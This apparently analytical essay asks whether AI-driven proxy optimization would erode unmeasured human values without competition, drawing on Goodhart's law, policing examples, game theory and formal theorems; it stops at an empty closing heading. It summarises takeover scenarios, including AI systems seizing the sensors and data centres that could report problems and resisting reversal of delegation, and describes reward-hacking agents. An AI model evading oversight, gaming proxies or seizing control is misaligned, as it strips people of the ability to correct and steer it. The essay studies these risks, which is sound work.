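# Would a single actor without competitors still lose unmeasured values to AI?

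## Two explanations of how AI could erode what people value

Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) describe a powerful system that escapes control and quickly does great harm. Others describe a slow loss, in which companies, police forces and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. The systems become very good at raising figures such as profit or public approval, and society stops taking account of things people care about that no figure measures. Some writers who expect this outcome trace it to the goals that people give the systems. Others trace it to competition, in which anyone who refuses to use such systems loses out. The two explanations lead to different expectations about a world in which one company, government or AI project has no rivals.

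### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people value. City residents want to be safe, but safety can't be measured directly, so police chiefs count reported crimes and judge their officers by the count. Many American police departments do this through CompStat, a management system in which reported crime weighs heavily on patrol assignments, evaluations and promotions. The count is a fair guide to safety when little depends on it, but once careers depend on it, officers can improve it by recording fewer crimes as well as by preventing them.

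The second way is hard to detect because researchers see only the altered records. Eckhouse, who studied CompStat, built a measure of manipulation from a difference in how police departments can classify crimes. They can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that they have concluded it did not happen, but they cannot do this with other violent crimes. In her theoretical model, close monitoring by numbers can lead even officials who sincerely want to serve the public to spend their time on work that does not serve it.

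Proxy failure happens when optimizing a proxy eventually makes the thing it stands for worse. If a police department dismisses true reports as unfounded, its crime figures fall, but attackers stay free and the city becomes less safe. A proxy's unmeasured values are the things people care about that it leaves out. In policing, these include residents' trust in officers and the burden on people stopped for no good reason, which departments rarely track as closely as crime.

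Goodhart's law, the general rule behind such cases, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. That is a weaker claim than proxy failure, because further effort on the proxy may be wasted while the goal may stay where it was. They add that the importance of the effect depends on how much optimizing power people direct at the proxy, which is why they think it matters especially for AI.

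### Christiano's scenario: "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), applied this reasoning to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought that the familiar picture of a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong, and he offered a two-part alternative. The second part concerns AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves. The first, "You get what you measure", concerns proxies. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, reduced it to five steps:

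1. Already today, people find it easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure.
2. Machine learning is especially good at the easy-to-measure kind, so it widens the gap. (This holds only if researchers have not found a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what people want.)
3. People try to harness this ability. They design measurable proxies for what they care about and deploy AI systems that optimize them in law enforcement, legislation and the market.
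4. They give the systems more and more influence, until the systems that run law enforcement, for example, may be making all of its decisions.
5. The proxies come apart from the goals that people truly care about, but by then humanity cannot take back the influence. It has permanently lost some of its ability to steer its own course.

Much of the argument depends on the second step. Machine learning, roughly, tries many things and does more of whatever scores well, so it needs a score, preferably one that arrives soon. In Christiano's example, someone who wants a voter named Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep those that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no such test, because the answer may take years to appear and Bob may never be able to tell from events. *What failure looks like* gives other pairs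 with the same pattern, such as persuading a person versus helping that person find out what is true, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty versus increasing what they know.

Readers objected early on that people and institutions have always chased what they can count, so AI might add nothing new. Christiano replied that he was describing the techniques researchers actually use, and was not claiming that every possible AI must favour measurable goals. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* accepts, for the sake of summary, that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. It then questions whether the whole story is likely enough to worry about, though it does not present any of its objections as decisive.

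In this scenario, people notice problems and for a while correct them by improving the proxies and adding rules against abuse. But as the systems grow more complicated, correcting them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people delegate that too, to systems with measurable goals of their own. Meanwhile, most people really are getting richer. In Christiano's bluntest example, companies begin by delivering value to consumers, as measured by profit, and end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. There would be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone badly wrong.

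In this scenario, AI systems do not directly wipe out humanity. Clarke concluded that it would count as a catastrophe on the largest scale only if it led to lock-in, a state that nobody can reverse, and he proposed five causes of lock-in, from short-term incentives to resistance by the AI systems themselves. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the difficulty of reversing such a state to that of a society that has delegated its work to 100 billion new employees. The society has no other way to get the work done, and the employees, who now do nearly everything, could stop an attempt to undo the arrangement.

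### Where the first explanation puts the blame

Outer misalignment means that the objective on which developers train an AI system differs from what they want. If a police department wanted safety but trained a system to minimize reported crime, it would have an outer misalignment problem on the first day, before anything had gone wrong. Clarke tells the story this way in a later, shorter summary, in which developers used easily measured proxy goals in training and those goals did not push the systems towards what people wanted.

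Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what the person or body it works for wants. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its employer wants them is still intent-aligned. Outer misalignment can undermine intent alignment, since a system trained hard on the wrong objective will probably pursue something other than its employer's wishes. A system trained on a good objective could also end up pursuing something else, and the second part of Christiano's account draws on that possibility.

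On this first explanation, the damage starts with the objective, but Christiano also considered rivalry. He expected that some states might "really put on the brakes" and would then fall behind economically and militarily. He also thought that if AI progress were very fast, essentially the same basic problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world, which suggests that rivalry is not essential. Readers can find support for either explanation in his essay, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

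### Alexander's explanation: traps that nobody wants

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known statement of the rival explanation in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay about human civilization in general that discusses AI only towards the end. Alexander took Moloch, the god who demands child sacrifice in the Bible, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and used the name for the process by which competitors give up what they love to win. Others have since adopted the name. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *“Moloch's bargain”?*, traced the title of a 2025 paper on AI, "Moloch's Bargain", to Alexander's essay.

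One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. The figures come from his *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017, about five years after writing it. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but it produces waste that lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake by $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that removes the waste and costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms use it, each earns $700 a month.

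Now one owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The other owners see this and begin to do the same. When 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than when everybody filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300. Turning his filter back on would not help him, because an owner earns $299 more a month with the filter off, whatever the others do. The filters therefore go off one after another until all thousand farms earn nothing again. A voluntary agreement has the same problem, because the one owner who refuses to sign earns $999.

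This is a coordination failure, in which each actor does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than they could have been by agreement. Every owner in the story understands the lake perfectly and none has mistaken a proxy for the real goal, so more accurate measurement would change nothing. Alexander generalizes that when people compete over one thing, someone eventually finds a way to gain an edge by sacrificing something else. Those who do so prosper and the rest disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an edge any more and the thing they sacrificed is gone.

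Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this is too pessimistic because it seems to assume wholly selfish people, and suggests that assuming 95% selfishness would remove much of the problem. As a rough check, suppose a 95% selfish fish farmer counts a dollar lost by a neighbour as five cents lost by himself. Turning off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other farms $999, which he counts as about $50, so he still turns it off. To keep it on, he would have to count his neighbours' dollars at about 30 cents each. With other figures a little kindness would be enough, so the objection works against some traps but not others.

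Three more terms describe how hard such a trap is to escape. Competitive pressure is the threat of losing money, power or position to a rival who accepts a worse trade-off. Slack is the resources an actor can spend on things other than survival. Alexander thinks that the present age has an unusual amount of slack, which is why people can still pursue art and philosophy, but that technology may use it up. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an AI system that serves its users' real aims over one that does not. A company with plenty of slack can pay this tax, but one that is barely surviving cannot, even if its managers want to, so its customers get the cheaper system.

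Alexander also saw dangers other than competition. Near the end of the essay, he describes two bad outcomes. In one, competing minds that can copy and edit themselves strip out everything that does not help them compete. In the other, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) optimizes an arbitrary target because its makers failed to direct it properly. This second outcome requires no rivals. He hoped that a single "Gardener", a power above all others that optimizes for human values, would end the competition, but that depends on someone first getting its objective right.

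### What hangs on the answer

If competition causes the damage, ending the rivalry should reduce it. States could sign a treaty limiting which systems they deploy, AI companies could merge, or governments could pool their efforts in a single project. If the damage comes from the objective the systems are trained on, these measures would only delay it. A single project would still have to train its systems on something measurable, so it would eventually cause the same damage unless its researchers used the delay to find a better objective.

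Choosing the wrong explanation would do serious harm. If people wrongly blamed competition, they would concentrate enormous power in one body and still lose their unmeasured values. They might instead wrongly blame the objective and build intent-aligned systems, only for firms and armies to choose cheaper ones. Both causes may also contribute, with bad objectives starting the drift and competition preventing anyone from stopping it, in which case removing either one would help.

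### Three kinds of single actor

A single actor is one decision-maker with no rival able to displace it. The three kinds that come up in these arguments remove different amounts of competition. A monopoly has no serious rival in its own market, but a state can still tax it or break it up. A world government faces no foreign armies, but factions inside it may still fight for office. A sole AI developer is the only organization able to build the most capable systems, but it and its customers may still compete with others for everything else.

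In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. An ordinary monopoly falls well short of this, and a world government on Earth would also fall short if independent space colonies lay within reach. An AI developer could become a singleton if its lead were large enough to let it stop everyone else from catching up.

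A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could be one, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on each other. A singleton may contain many people and groups pursuing different aims, as a liberal democracy does. According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The fish farmers' problem is of the same type on a small scale. A single owner of all thousand farms would run every filter, because each one costs $300 a month and returns $1 at every farm, or $1,000 in total.

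Bostrom also saw a disadvantage in a singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, although he thought a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

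## How to test the claim by removing competition

We can test the claim only with a thought experiment, because we can't observe the coming century both with and without rival states and companies. We start with a world in which AI does the damage that Christiano described, remove the rivals, keep everything else the same, and work out what happens. If the damage still occurs, it did not need competition, but if it shrinks or disappears, competition was at least part of the cause.

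### What changes and what stays the same

Suppose fifty cities compete for residents and employers, who choose between them partly by their crime figures. Every city buys the same AI system, which the supplier has trained to lower reported crime, to dispatch officers and decide which complaints they pursue. Ten years later, reported crime is low everywhere, largely because residents have given up calling the police. The test is to imagine the fifty cities merged into one state that nobody can leave and no neighbour can threaten.

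The merger removes only the rivals who could take money, power or position from the actor. The residents, officers and supplier remain, and the AI is as capable as before. If the new state used weaker software, it might do less damage for that reason alone.

The quality of the objectives also has to stay the same, so the state's system still works to lower reported crime. For this test, a good objective captures what the system's owner wants, and a system that learns it properly is intent-aligned. A bad objective leaves out something the owner cares about. An army's AI system can therefore have a good objective and still be a disaster for the people it attacks.

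The merged government must also have the same aims as the mayors, who wanted real safety and a reputation for providing it. If a saint or a tyrant ran it instead, a different outcome could come from the new ruler's aims rather than from the lack of competition.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posed an early form of the test in a 2020 comment on Clarke's essay. Clarke's example of short-term incentives at work was American predictive policing. Police departments with crime targets and small budgets do better on those targets with cheap algorithms, even ones biased against people of colour, than by hiring staff to think about fairness. A chief who sees the problem would hurt his own career by acting on it. Shah wondered whether people would really choose differently if they had "dictatorial power" and could consider long-term effects. He framed the choice as less crime at lower cost with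 a biased algorithm, or more crime at higher cost with only human bias. If a far-sighted dictator would still pick the algorithm, the pressure on police chiefs does not explain its use.

Shah called this a nitpick and said he knew very little about the scale of the problem. Clarke accepted the point, but added that choosing the algorithm now could entrench it, or set a precedent for using similar systems later, when they are more capable and the harm is greater.

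Unlike a police chief, Shah's dictator has no rivals and takes the long view. If he rejected the algorithm, either difference could be the reason. A dictator with no more foresight than the average police chief might well keep it, since the crime figures look good. A clean test would therefore remove competition while holding the actor's aims and foresight fixed, and vary foresight separately.

### What counts as failure

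In the mildest kind of failure, the proxy and the value diverge. Clarke reports that in one year New York's recorded crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true drop was about 40%. He took the figures from a podcast, so they are rough. By these figures, the official number was badly wrong, but crime had still fallen a lot. A single actor would probably have some such gaps too.

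The failure is more serious if the damage is large. Clarke thinks CompStat may have been this serious, because police under pressure over their numbers harmed victims by leaving crimes unrecorded and harmed other people by targeting them unjustly. Cities also introduced other successful programmes at the time, so CompStat may deserve less credit for the fall in crime than it got. Clarke is less worried about "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to produce papers. It does some harm to research, but much important work continues, and nobody has an obviously better system.

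The damage may also be permanent, whatever its size. Clarke lists several worlds that might result from lock-in. In the worst, humans lose nearly all their power and slowly die out. In the best, people lead fairly worthwhile lives, much better than today's, but humanity never makes full use of the universe's resources. Few people living in that world would notice this permanent loss.

Competition may explain why a society makes a harmful change but not why it can't reverse it. Clarke's example is the agricultural revolution, which arguably made human life worse for thousands of years by spreading epidemics, straining bodies and narrowing diets. Communities had a competitive reason to take up farming, because farmers could support larger populations and eventually displaced foragers. But after some generations, a farming community could not have returned to foraging even if every hostile neighbour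 had vanished, because it had too many people to feed and had probably lost the skills.

So it matters when the rivals disappear. Removing them before anyone farmed might have prevented the change, but doing so a thousand years later would have reversed nothing. Similarly, a world government that exists before AI systems run the economy is in a very different position from one that takes over afterwards.

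### Four possible worlds

Rivals may be present or absent, and so may bad objectives, which gives four worlds to compare.

| | Good objectives | Bad objectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals** | Damage here would show that competition can cause it even when every system does what its owner wants. | Both explanations predict damage here, so finding it does not help to choose between them. |
| **No rivals** | Damage here would need some other cause, such as the single actor's own aims. | Damage here would show that bad objectives are enough without competition. |

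Most warnings describe a world with both competition and unmeasured values. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a detailed example. AI systems build factories, manage investments and design drones, until people can no longer judge the decisions, only the results. For a while people still understand enough to shut the systems down, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance, so none does. By then the systems' only real goal is that no problem ever gets reported, and in the end they seize the sensors and data centres that could have reported one.

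Without rivals, a world government in Christiano's story could switch off the factories while people still understood them, but it would have no better way of measuring whether things were going well. Nobody in the story knows how to build better sensors, and every new safeguard has to optimize something people can already measure. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He made alignment harder, and society more competent, than he expects them to be.

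The fish farmers illustrate the case with rivals and good objectives, since every owner gets exactly what he asks for and they all end up poor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Even if every system follows its user's intentions, competition may push people to rely on AI more and more, until human feedback no longer steers society. The AI researcher Andrew Critch went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), with stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. People disagree about whether the systems in such stories really have good objectives.

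Some theory also covers the case of bad objectives and no rivals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents toy models in which catastrophe remains possible even though researchers can enforce strong guarantees about how closely the AI's values match their own. The models show that damage can happen in this case but not how likely it is, because a probability would depend on how likely each possible flawed objective is, and the paper makes no assumption about that.

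The fourth world has neither fault, so it is the control condition, and any damage in it counts against both explanations. The online essay *alignment is not all you need* removes problems one at a time. After supposing that people have solved alignment and "magically" achieved global coordination, it still finds a problem in how power is distributed. A system that faithfully serves the only actor in the world may serve nobody else.

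### Dividing the blame

A cause is necessary if the damage would not have happened without it. A sufficient cause brings about the damage whether or not the other cause is present. A contributing cause makes the damage larger or more likely, and may be neither necessary nor sufficient. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, includes a comment that describes systems of many interacting AI agents in this way, as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk on their own.

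An invented example shows how these causes combine. Measure the loss of unmeasured values on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the loss is 0 with neither fault, 5 with rivals only, 20 with bad objectives only and 90 with both. Whether competition was necessary then depends on how much loss counts as failure:

- If any loss counts, either fault is sufficient and neither is necessary.
- If failure means a loss above 10, bad objectives are both necessary and sufficient. Rivals are neither, though they make the loss much larger.
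- If failure means a loss above 50, both faults are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a single actor would fail, because one counts any loss as failure and the other counts only catastrophe.

The sizes of the reductions are also misleading. With both faults present, the loss is 90 points. Removing the rivals cuts it to 20, a reduction of 70, and removing the bad objectives instead cuts it to 5, a reduction of 85. The two reductions add up to 155, more than the total loss. Bad objectives alone cause 20 points of damage and rivals alone cause 5. The other 65 appear only when both faults are present, so removing either one eliminates all 65. Someone who tested only the first removal might report that competition causes 78% of the damage, and someone who tested only the second might report that bad objectives cause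 94%.

Game theory has a standard way to share out such a total. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists first used the Shapley value to divide a financial surplus fairly among producers who had created it together, and that it also works for "abstract players", which need not be people. That allows its use here, where the players are two faults. Researchers also use it to divide blame between agents, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. With two causes, $i$ and $j$, and a loss $Y$, the share of cause $i$ is

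$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[Y(i) - Y(\text{neither})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[Y(\text{both}) - Y(j)]$$

Rivals add 5 points of damage if they come first and 70 if second, an average of 37.5. Bad objectives add 20 if they come first and 85 if second, an average of 52.5. These shares now add up to 90. *MACIE* (2025), which uses the general formula to explain the behaviour of groups of AI agents, lists this property along with equal shares for identical agents. The method gives each fault the damage it causes separately plus half of the extra 65 points they cause together.

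Removing competition might also leave the loss unchanged even if competition alone could cause it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) discusses two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. If either bullet would have killed, the victim would have died without the first assassin and also without the second, so neither is a necessary cause. Competition and bad objectives might work the same way. If the loss were 90 with either fault alone and 90 with both, removing competition would not reduce the loss, and a careless reader of the test would conclude that competition is harmless. The Shapley value would attribute 45 to each fault.

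The shares are not a guide to policy, however, because a government that can end the rivalry but cannot improve the objectives would save 70 in the first example and 0 in the second, whatever the shares are. They don't measure guilt either. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that when people work together, the Shapley value may give more blame to whoever contributed more to the task, which does not match most people's idea of responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* is cautious about numerical responsibility scores in general. A score may mean little in itself, but it can be used to rank causes by importance.

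*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions between several people, organizations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is a counterfactual test like the one described here, but it changes one thing at a time. If a thousand companies all use systems with bad objectives, correcting one company's system prevents almost nothing, so the harm may qualify as structural even though correcting all thousand might prevent nearly all of it. In the invented example, correcting them all would save 85 points out of 90.

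A harm can therefore be structural without competition being the main thing to fix. Shah and colleagues allow for this, saying that their risk areas overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post, warns that anyone estimating what proportion of the risk is structural must first specify which concept they mean.

### The rivalry that remains

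A real single actor would not match the bottom row of the table exactly, because it would still face some rivalry. A monopoly's customers can often turn to a substitute, as when the only railway in a country loses freight to lorries, and its investors can move their money elsewhere. The state that taxes it may also have rivals and pass that pressure on. In Christiano's 2021 story, the American defence establishment's top priority is to keep the AI boom moving as quickly as China's. A government in that position would push a domestic monopoly to deploy its systems fast, even if no other company threatened the monopoly.

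In a democratic world government, a faction that promises lower crime figures may beat one that explains why the figures are unreliable. Because both factions know this, the pressure to optimize the proxy comes from elections instead of rival cities. A dictatorship would have less of this pressure, although its officials could still compete for promotion by reporting good numbers.

A sole AI developer could refuse to sell systems with bad objectives without losing its customers to another supplier. But two banks that rent the same AI will both want the version that brings in the most deposits, and the developer may want the revenue. Inside the company, teams compete for computing power and credit. If AI agents do the teams' work, they may compete in the same way. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a system made entirely of compliant parts can still behave unsafely because of the incentives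 and connections between them.

Several actors can also be present without competing much. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites research in which pricing agents built on language models, in markets with only a few sellers, settled on prices above the competitive level by themselves. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with his post and commented online as tkgilbert, recommended looking at the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, instead of what particular firms do. For this test, that means finding out who could still take something from the actor, and what they could take, before treating it as a single actor.

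### Why the test is never clean

The most serious objection is that nobody can remove competition without changing other things. Merging the fifty cities also removes the better-run neighbour that Bostrom's reformers could point to, such as a city where residents still call the police. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* makes a similar point about a single aligned AI system. If its alignment is subtly wrong, or if conditions move beyond those it was trained on, no other system can take over and no competitor can expose the mistake.

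Removing competition may also change the actor's aims. A mayor who fears losing employers and residents to the next city has to care about some of what residents want. Once residents cannot leave, that reason disappears, and the government may care mostly about staying in office. It may instead become more generous, because it can now spend money on things that bring no competitive advantage. We cannot tell from the thought experiment which would happen.

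Without competitors, the AI itself would probably be different, because rivalry is one reason companies and states build it so quickly. Christiano thought his story would be much less scary if progress were much slower, mainly because people would have more time to solve the problems. A single actor in no hurry might therefore develop better objectives for its AI, although the test assumes the quality of those objectives stays the same.

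Removing the rivals while holding everything else fixed shows how much of the damage depends on the rivalry itself. Letting the information, the aims and the speed of progress change as well shows what would happen if someone actually abolished competition. The two results can differ widely. In the invented example, removing competition with everything else fixed cuts the loss by 70 points, from 90 to 20. If the single actor then failed to notice problems that a rival would have exposed, and its loss rose to 50, the reduction would be only 40 points. If it used the extra time to improve its objectives, and its loss fell to 10, the reduction would be 80 points.

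## How one optimizer with no rivals can fail

The world with bad objectives and no rivals is the easiest of the four compared above to study mathematically, because a model of it needs only one decision-maker. The standard model comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which examines when an incomplete objective does harm. The paper opens with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then starved because his wish made no exception for food.

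### The model

The model has one person and one machine. The person cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. She can change the world only through the machine. She can't list everything she cares about, so she gives the machine a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. It then gradually changes the world, raising the proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

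A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute. Its true value to the person is $U(s)$. Limited resources restrict the possible states to those with $C(s) \le 0$, and attribute $i$ cannot fall below a minimum $b_i$. Both $U$ and $C$ rise with every attribute. The proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes.

The model has only one machine and one owner, so the person loses nothing to anyone else, and the only scarcity is physical.

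Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. It eventually falls below its starting level for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen. A website with no competitors would go through the same stages, because nothing in the calculation depends on users being able to leave.

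### The theorem

If the machine's changes settle at some final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute inside the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This holds however much the person values the neglected attribute, because the score does not include it.

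The person might still gain more than she loses. The main theorem gives two conditions under which she does not. First, for any chosen level of true value, however low, the set of states that respect the resource limit and are worth at least that much must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than the chosen level. Second, some attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, pushing the proxy towards its maximum eventually takes true value below the chosen level and keeps it there. A lower level may require an attribute that can fall further, so an unlimited loss requires one that can get worse without limit.

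The theorem applies to every route the machine might take and every incomplete proxy the person might pick, so a better optimization method would not help her. Conversely, if the set is not compact, the machine can reach the highest possible score on some proxy without permanently lowering true value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe an ordinary kind of situation in which the set is compact. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra value from a little more of it, divided by the extra resources it uses:

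$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

A single optimizer can fail in this way if three conditions hold. The value of another unit of each attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows, the attributes add separately to value and to resource use, and the resources needed for another unit do not shrink towards zero. Most people's wants are roughly like this. For example, a tenth loaf of bread matters less to a family than the first.

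### An example with police work

Suppose the state formed from the fifty merged cities has 100 units of police effort. It spends $m$ units on lowering reported crime and $u$ units on other work, such as keeping residents' trust, so $m + u = 100$. The true value of policing is $\ln m + \ln u$. Only $m$ is measured, and the state's AI system raises it as far as it can.

| Measured work, $m$ | Unmeasured work, $u$ | Proxy, $\ln m$ | True value, $\ln m + \ln u$ |
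|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 2.996 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.912 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.382 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.595 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.604 | 2.30 |

Moving effort to measured work raises true value at first. At $m = 20$, moving one unit adds about 0.05 to true value and subtracts about 0.0125, so the state is right to make the change. At $m = 50$ the gain and the loss are equal. At $m = 99$ the proxy still rises, but the next step adds about 0.01 to true value for each unit moved and subtracts about 1. Between the last two rows the proxy rises by 0.009 while true value drops by 2.29. If the system cut unmeasured work to a thousandth of a unit, true value would be about −2.30, and it would keep falling without limit as $u$ approached zero.

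The example lies just outside the theorem, which assumes that every attribute can take any value, because it uses logarithms, which are defined only for positive numbers. It meets the other conditions, and the loss occurs for the reason the theorem gives. The merged state has no neighbour to fear, but its system still neglects residents' trust because trust adds nothing to the score.

### How much of the alarm survives

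The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that a machine which fully optimizes an incomplete proxy drives everything outside it to the minimum. He doubts that compactness explains why this is bad, partly because the minimum may be high enough to protect people. If the law required the merged state to keep at least 30 units on unmeasured work, its system would stop at $m = 70$, where true value is 7.65, up from 7.38 at the start. With a legal minimum of 10, it would end at 6.80, which is worse than doing nothing. The state gains only if the minimum is above 20.

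Compactness also excludes every scale on which value has a lower limit, although proxies can fail badly on those scales too. Multiplying $m$ and $u$ in the police example, instead of adding their logarithms, would rank the five rows the same way. Their values would be 1,600, 2,500, 1,600, 99 and about 10, and no outcome could be worth less than zero. The unlimited loss in the logarithm version comes from the choice of scale, but a fall from 2,500 to about 10 would still be a serious loss.

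Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum, so fully optimizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if the present state has some unmeasured attribute above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then makes people worse off than they are now. In the police example, Minimal Balance holds if the legal minimum is below 50, and Actual Balance holds if it is below 20.

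Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and he connects it with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to remove a fence until you know why it was built. The condition is less convincing for an institution that already neglects what it does not measure. Actual Balance fails for a police force that does only the legal minimum of unmeasured work, because the force cannot legally cut that work any further.

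The remaining conclusion is more modest than unlimited loss but still worrying. If unmeasured values currently get some weight, optimizing a fixed proxy for long enough will make things worse than they are now. Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, do not show how long that takes, and he thinks it foolish to hope that we will all be dead before it happens. He also notes that the model has no strategic interaction. Explaining a price war would require adding it, but the police state ends up at $m = 99.9$ without it.

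### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can also go wrong while including everything people care about, for example by giving the parts the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* covers this case and others. In its story, researchers train one agent until its values pass some test of closeness to human values, and then they deploy it. An optimizer, in the paper's definition, starts from the probability of each state of the world, a target and an amount of optimizing power $k$, and produces new probabilities. It has to meet four conditions:

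1. With no optimizing power, the probabilities stay as they were.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as optimizing power grows.
3. As optimizing power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum.
4. The expected value of the target approaches the maximum.

When values are bounded, as in all the paper's results, the third and fourth conditions are equivalent. One optimizer that fits the definition multiplies the probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is the target's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A target is catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it, from any starting probabilities, drives expected human value to its lowest possible level as $k$ grows.

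One theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, none of which people consider perfect. The test limits the share of states on which the agent may disagree with people. If this limit allows even one disagreement, an agent with a catastrophic target can pass. The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 disagrees with people on only a quarter of the states, yet it will steer the trains into each other. With twenty switches there would be more than a million settings, and a single mistake like this would still cause a crash.

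If the world varies continuously, every test of this type will let some catastrophic target pass, even if the test requires the agent's values to differ from human values by no more than a small amount almost everywhere. The proof constructs such a target by adding to human values, at the worst state, a spike so narrow that the test almost never samples it.

The case of wrong weights is closest to the police example. Suppose the state learns to measure trust perfectly and includes it, but gives measured work 999 times the weight, so the system maximizes $999 \ln m + \ln u$. The system stops at $m = 99.9$, where true value is 2.30, the same as in the last row of the table. By the theorem for such proxies, some proxy that includes every attribute and rewards more of each will push true value to a given level or below if and only if there is a state of the world, with true value at or below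 that level, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

These theorems require unlimited optimizing power and leave open how likely a catastrophic target is. The paper acknowledges that the spike is not a natural result of training and that most natural targets that pass a strict test would probably suit people well. It also suggests using quantilizers, which choose from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the very best.

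*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an error that people make more readily than a spike. In its main example, an agent can reach a final goal that gives a large reward, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little. It can instead stay at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final one. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent gets more reward per unit of time by staying there forever. A charity would make the same mistake if it gave its managers some credit for money in the bank and they stopped spending it on the poor.

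### What the remedies ask of the operator

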